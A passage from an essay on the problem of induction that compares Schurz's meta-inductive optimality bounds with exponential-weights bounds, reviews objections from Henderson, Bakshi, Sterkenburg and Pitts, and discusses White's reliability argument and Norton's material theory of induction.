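The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln m/n), and it then equals √(n ln m/2). The average shortfall per round is therefore at most √(ln m/(2n)).

With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and the total shortfall is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per round. The next table compares the two bounds for ten predictors.

| Rounds | Schurz's weights | Exponential weights |
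|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.339 |
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The bounds assume nothing about the events, but they hold only under certain conditions. The pool must be finite and fixed from the start, and the meta-inductivist must see every forecast before announcing one. Losses must lie between 0 and 1. The loss function must also be convex, meaning that the loss from an average of several forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. This rules out games in which predictors must answer yes or no and are scored only as right or wrong. For the smaller bound, we must also know the number of rounds in advance, because η depends on it.

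This guarantee is much better than Reichenbach's, because it holds after a stated number of rounds and covers series with no limiting frequency. But it only compares the meta-inductivist with the pool. If the best of ten predictors has an average loss of 0.45 over 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's may be as high as 0.484, which is hardly better than always announcing one-half. The guarantee also doesn't protect any particular forecast. It allows a total shortfall of up to 34 over 1,010 rounds, so the meta-inductivist could match the best predictor for 1,000 rounds and then be completely wrong in the next ten, when that predictor is right.

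### From meta-induction back to ordinary induction

In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) also tries to justify ordinary, object-level induction, in two steps. The first is the mathematical result about meta-induction. The second is that object-level induction has been more successful than its rivals so far, so meta-induction now gives a reason to prefer it. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the reason for trusting track records comes from the mathematics and not from experience.

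The predictor with the best record doesn't always have most of the weight, however. Suppose one predictor in a pool of ten has an average loss of 0.10, the other nine have 0.15, and we use exponential weights with η = 0.136. After 50 rounds the best predictor has only 13% of the weight. After 1,000 rounds it has 99%, and the meta-inductivist's forecasts are practically the same as the best predictor's. Leah Henderson objected that Schurz's second step needs the two methods to approximate each other in an implausible way. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) agreed that her condition was too strong but argued that a much weaker one is enough.

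Bakshi raises a different objection, that at any stage many methods have exactly the same success rate as object-level induction but will disagree with it later. In the running example, Laplace's rule applied to successes and Laplace's rule applied to hits have identical records after ten trials. If they are the only two predictors in the pool, they have equal weights, and the meta-inductivist averages their forecasts of 11/12 and 1/12 to get 1/2 for trial eleven. Adding eight predictors that also swap the labels at trial eleven, but swap them back at various later trials, lowers the average to 1/6. The ten successes are the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on which predictors are in the pool, much as a Bayesian forecast depends on the prior.

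The bound also covers only accessible predictors, those whose forecasts and records the meta-inductivist can see. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, doesn't consider this a drawback, because a method nobody can access is irrelevant to what we should believe. That seems right for an inaccessible clairvoyant, but new methods are harder to dismiss. Sterkenburg (2018), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that allows for a growing pool of predictors. If someone invents a predictor after round 500, we could calculate how it would have scored in the earlier rounds. But anyone can design a predictor that fits a known record perfectly, so we need some reason to treat such scores differently from scores for forecasts made in advance.

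Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, thinks Schurz has largely solved the short-run problem that troubled Reichenbach's argument, but finds a related difficulty when people disagree about parts of the past record. Schurz's result is an improvement for 1,000 rounds and an agreed record, but for the ten rounds in the running example, Schurz's own bound is 1, which rules out nothing, and the smaller bound is still 0.34.

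### White's argument for reliability

Schurz settles for optimality because he thinks nobody can prove induction reliable. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2015 that we can show by reasoning alone that induction is reliable. He claims that inductive methods succeed in far more of the possible sequences of events than they fail in, so if we have no reason to favour any sequence, we should expect induction to work.

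Schurz replied in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) that all prediction methods do equally well when their scores are counted over every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, one simple inductive method predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far, and predicts success in a tie. Over ten trials, exactly one sequence of outcomes produces each pattern of right and wrong predictions. We can construct that sequence trial by trial, making the outcome match the prediction where the pattern requires a right answer and differ from it elsewhere. The 1,024 patterns therefore correspond one to one with the 1,024 sequences. Since 56 patterns have at least eight right answers, the method gets at least eight predictions right in 56 sequences.

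The same proof works for the opposite method, which always predicts the rarer outcome, so that method also gets at least eight predictions right in 56 sequences. It does very well, for instance, when successes and failures alternate. White would say that a more sophisticated inductive method would detect the alternation. Schurz answers that any definite procedure for choosing between patterns is itself a prediction method, so the proof applies to it too.

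Methods that can abstain or announce numbers between 0 and 1 need a separate result. Someone who always announces one-half never does very well or very badly. But if every sequence is equally probable, every method has the same expected success rate of one-half, because past outcomes don't change the probability of the next one. A method that scores very well on more sequences than another must therefore score worse than it on others.

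Schurz doesn't conclude that induction is unreliable, because we could give equal probabilities to all limiting frequencies instead of to all sequences, which leads to Laplace's rule. He sees no objective reason to prefer either distribution. White's argument requires such a reason, because counting sequences supports the argument only if all sequences are equally probable, and induction has no advantage on that assumption.

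Meta-induction also has an expected success rate of one-half if every sequence is equally probable. This doesn't contradict Schurz's bound, because on that assumption nearly all endless sequences are so irregular that no predictor without foreknowledge can do better than guessing in the long run. The meta-inductivist can therefore match the best of these predictors and still be right only half the time.

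### Norton's material theory

John Norton thinks it was a mistake to look for a general rule. According to his material theory of induction, particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences, and no rule applies everywhere. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who had prepared a single sample of radium chloride and inferred that every other sample would have the same crystalline form. Nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals had made this a good inference from one case. Similarly, a statistician can infer from a sample to a population if the sample was drawn at random.

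In *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, Norton applies this to Laplace's calculation about the sunrise. Laplace assumed that each day's sunrise is independent of the others, given a fixed but unknown rate. But the sun appears to rise because the Earth rotates, and only a cosmic catastrophe could stop that. The sun will rise every day until one happens, and might never rise again afterwards. A serious probability would require studying the stray bodies in our part of the galaxy that might hit the Earth. Norton acknowledges that Laplace qualified the figure, but objects that almost no real problem has the facts needed to justify using the rule.

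For example, we could count each morning that a person wakes up alive as a success. The next table compares Laplace's rule with the daily risks Norton calculates from American mortality tables.

| Person | Risk of not waking tomorrow, by Laplace's rule | Risk from mortality tables |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 311,000 |
| Woman aged 100 | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,020 |

Laplace's rule makes the risk about 43 times too high for the young man and 36 times too low for the old woman. Under the rule, every extra morning also makes the next one more likely, so the estimated risk falls with age when it should rise.

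Norton describes a case where the rule is correct. An urn holds a very large number of biased coins, and every possible bias is equally common. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The mix of coins in the urn justifies the uniform prior, and facts about coins justify assuming that the tosses are independent. If the first ten tosses are heads, the probability that the next ten are also heads is 11/21.

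On this theory, ten successes in an unspecified experiment don't justify any probability for the next ten. We first have to know whether the experiment involves a coin from Norton's urn, an engine with a sound valve or an igniter with ten charges. An engineer would handle the question the same way. The theory also means that we may have to go without a probability when the facts we know aren't detailed enough to support one.

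Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested that the material theory could help meta-induction by showing which methods count as inductive in a given field. Bakshi thinks the two approaches conflict, because meta-inductivists judge a method by its past successes, while for Norton only the facts matter. Curie's inference was good by Norton's standard before anyone could have shown that it had a superior track record.

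### The regress and Norton's answer

A fact can license an inference only if it is true, and we usually need induction to find out whether it is. Curie's inference relied on general facts about crystals. Scientists had inferred those facts from particular crystals, and those inferences needed further facts to license them. John Worrall objected that this chain must end at a first generalisation with nothing to license it. Thomas Kelly asked how someone who had observed only particular things could make a first inference beyond them.

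Norton answers both in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, the book that his 2025 article summarises. Scientists can provisionally adopt a general hypothesis and use it to draw conclusions from particular observations, but they must then find independent evidence for the hypothesis or give up the conclusions. Ptolemaic astronomers calculated distances to the planets by assuming that the planets' spheres were packed as closely as possible, but never found independent evidence for this assumption. Astronomers could also calculate distances from the Copernican hypothesis, which the success of Newton's mechanics later supported.

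Norton compares a mature science to an arch, whose stones hold each other up once the builders have removed the scaffolding. For example, historians' dates for ancient objects help scientists calibrate radiocarbon dating, which in turn helps confirm historians' dates. The claims support each other in a circle instead of resting on ever more general principles.

Norton argues that a circular justification is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. The usual attempt to justify induction by its past success leaves the answer undetermined, because other rules can be justified in the same circular way just as easily. Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who consults a crystal ball about whether crystal gazing will work and sees that it will. He also considered a rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so applying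 it to its own record predicts that it will succeed next time. Norton thinks the material theory avoids the problem because it has no universal rule to justify.

A further difficulty is that forecasters can use only the facts they know. If the igniter carries ten charges, that fact justifies forecasting a failure on trial eleven, but engineers who have never looked inside can't use it. Norton regards this as a question about belief rather than about the logic of evidence. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone who has to forecast the next ten trials must rely on what they believe the facts to be.

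Mutual support doesn't entirely remove Hume's problem either. All the evidence for a mature science comes from the past, so a second set of laws that agrees with the accepted ones up to tonight and differs from them tomorrow would fit that evidence equally well. The laws in this second set could also support each other just as closely. Norton holds that competition between rival systems is unstable because new evidence that strengthens one weakens the other, but no evidence could favor one of these two systems over the other until tomorrow.
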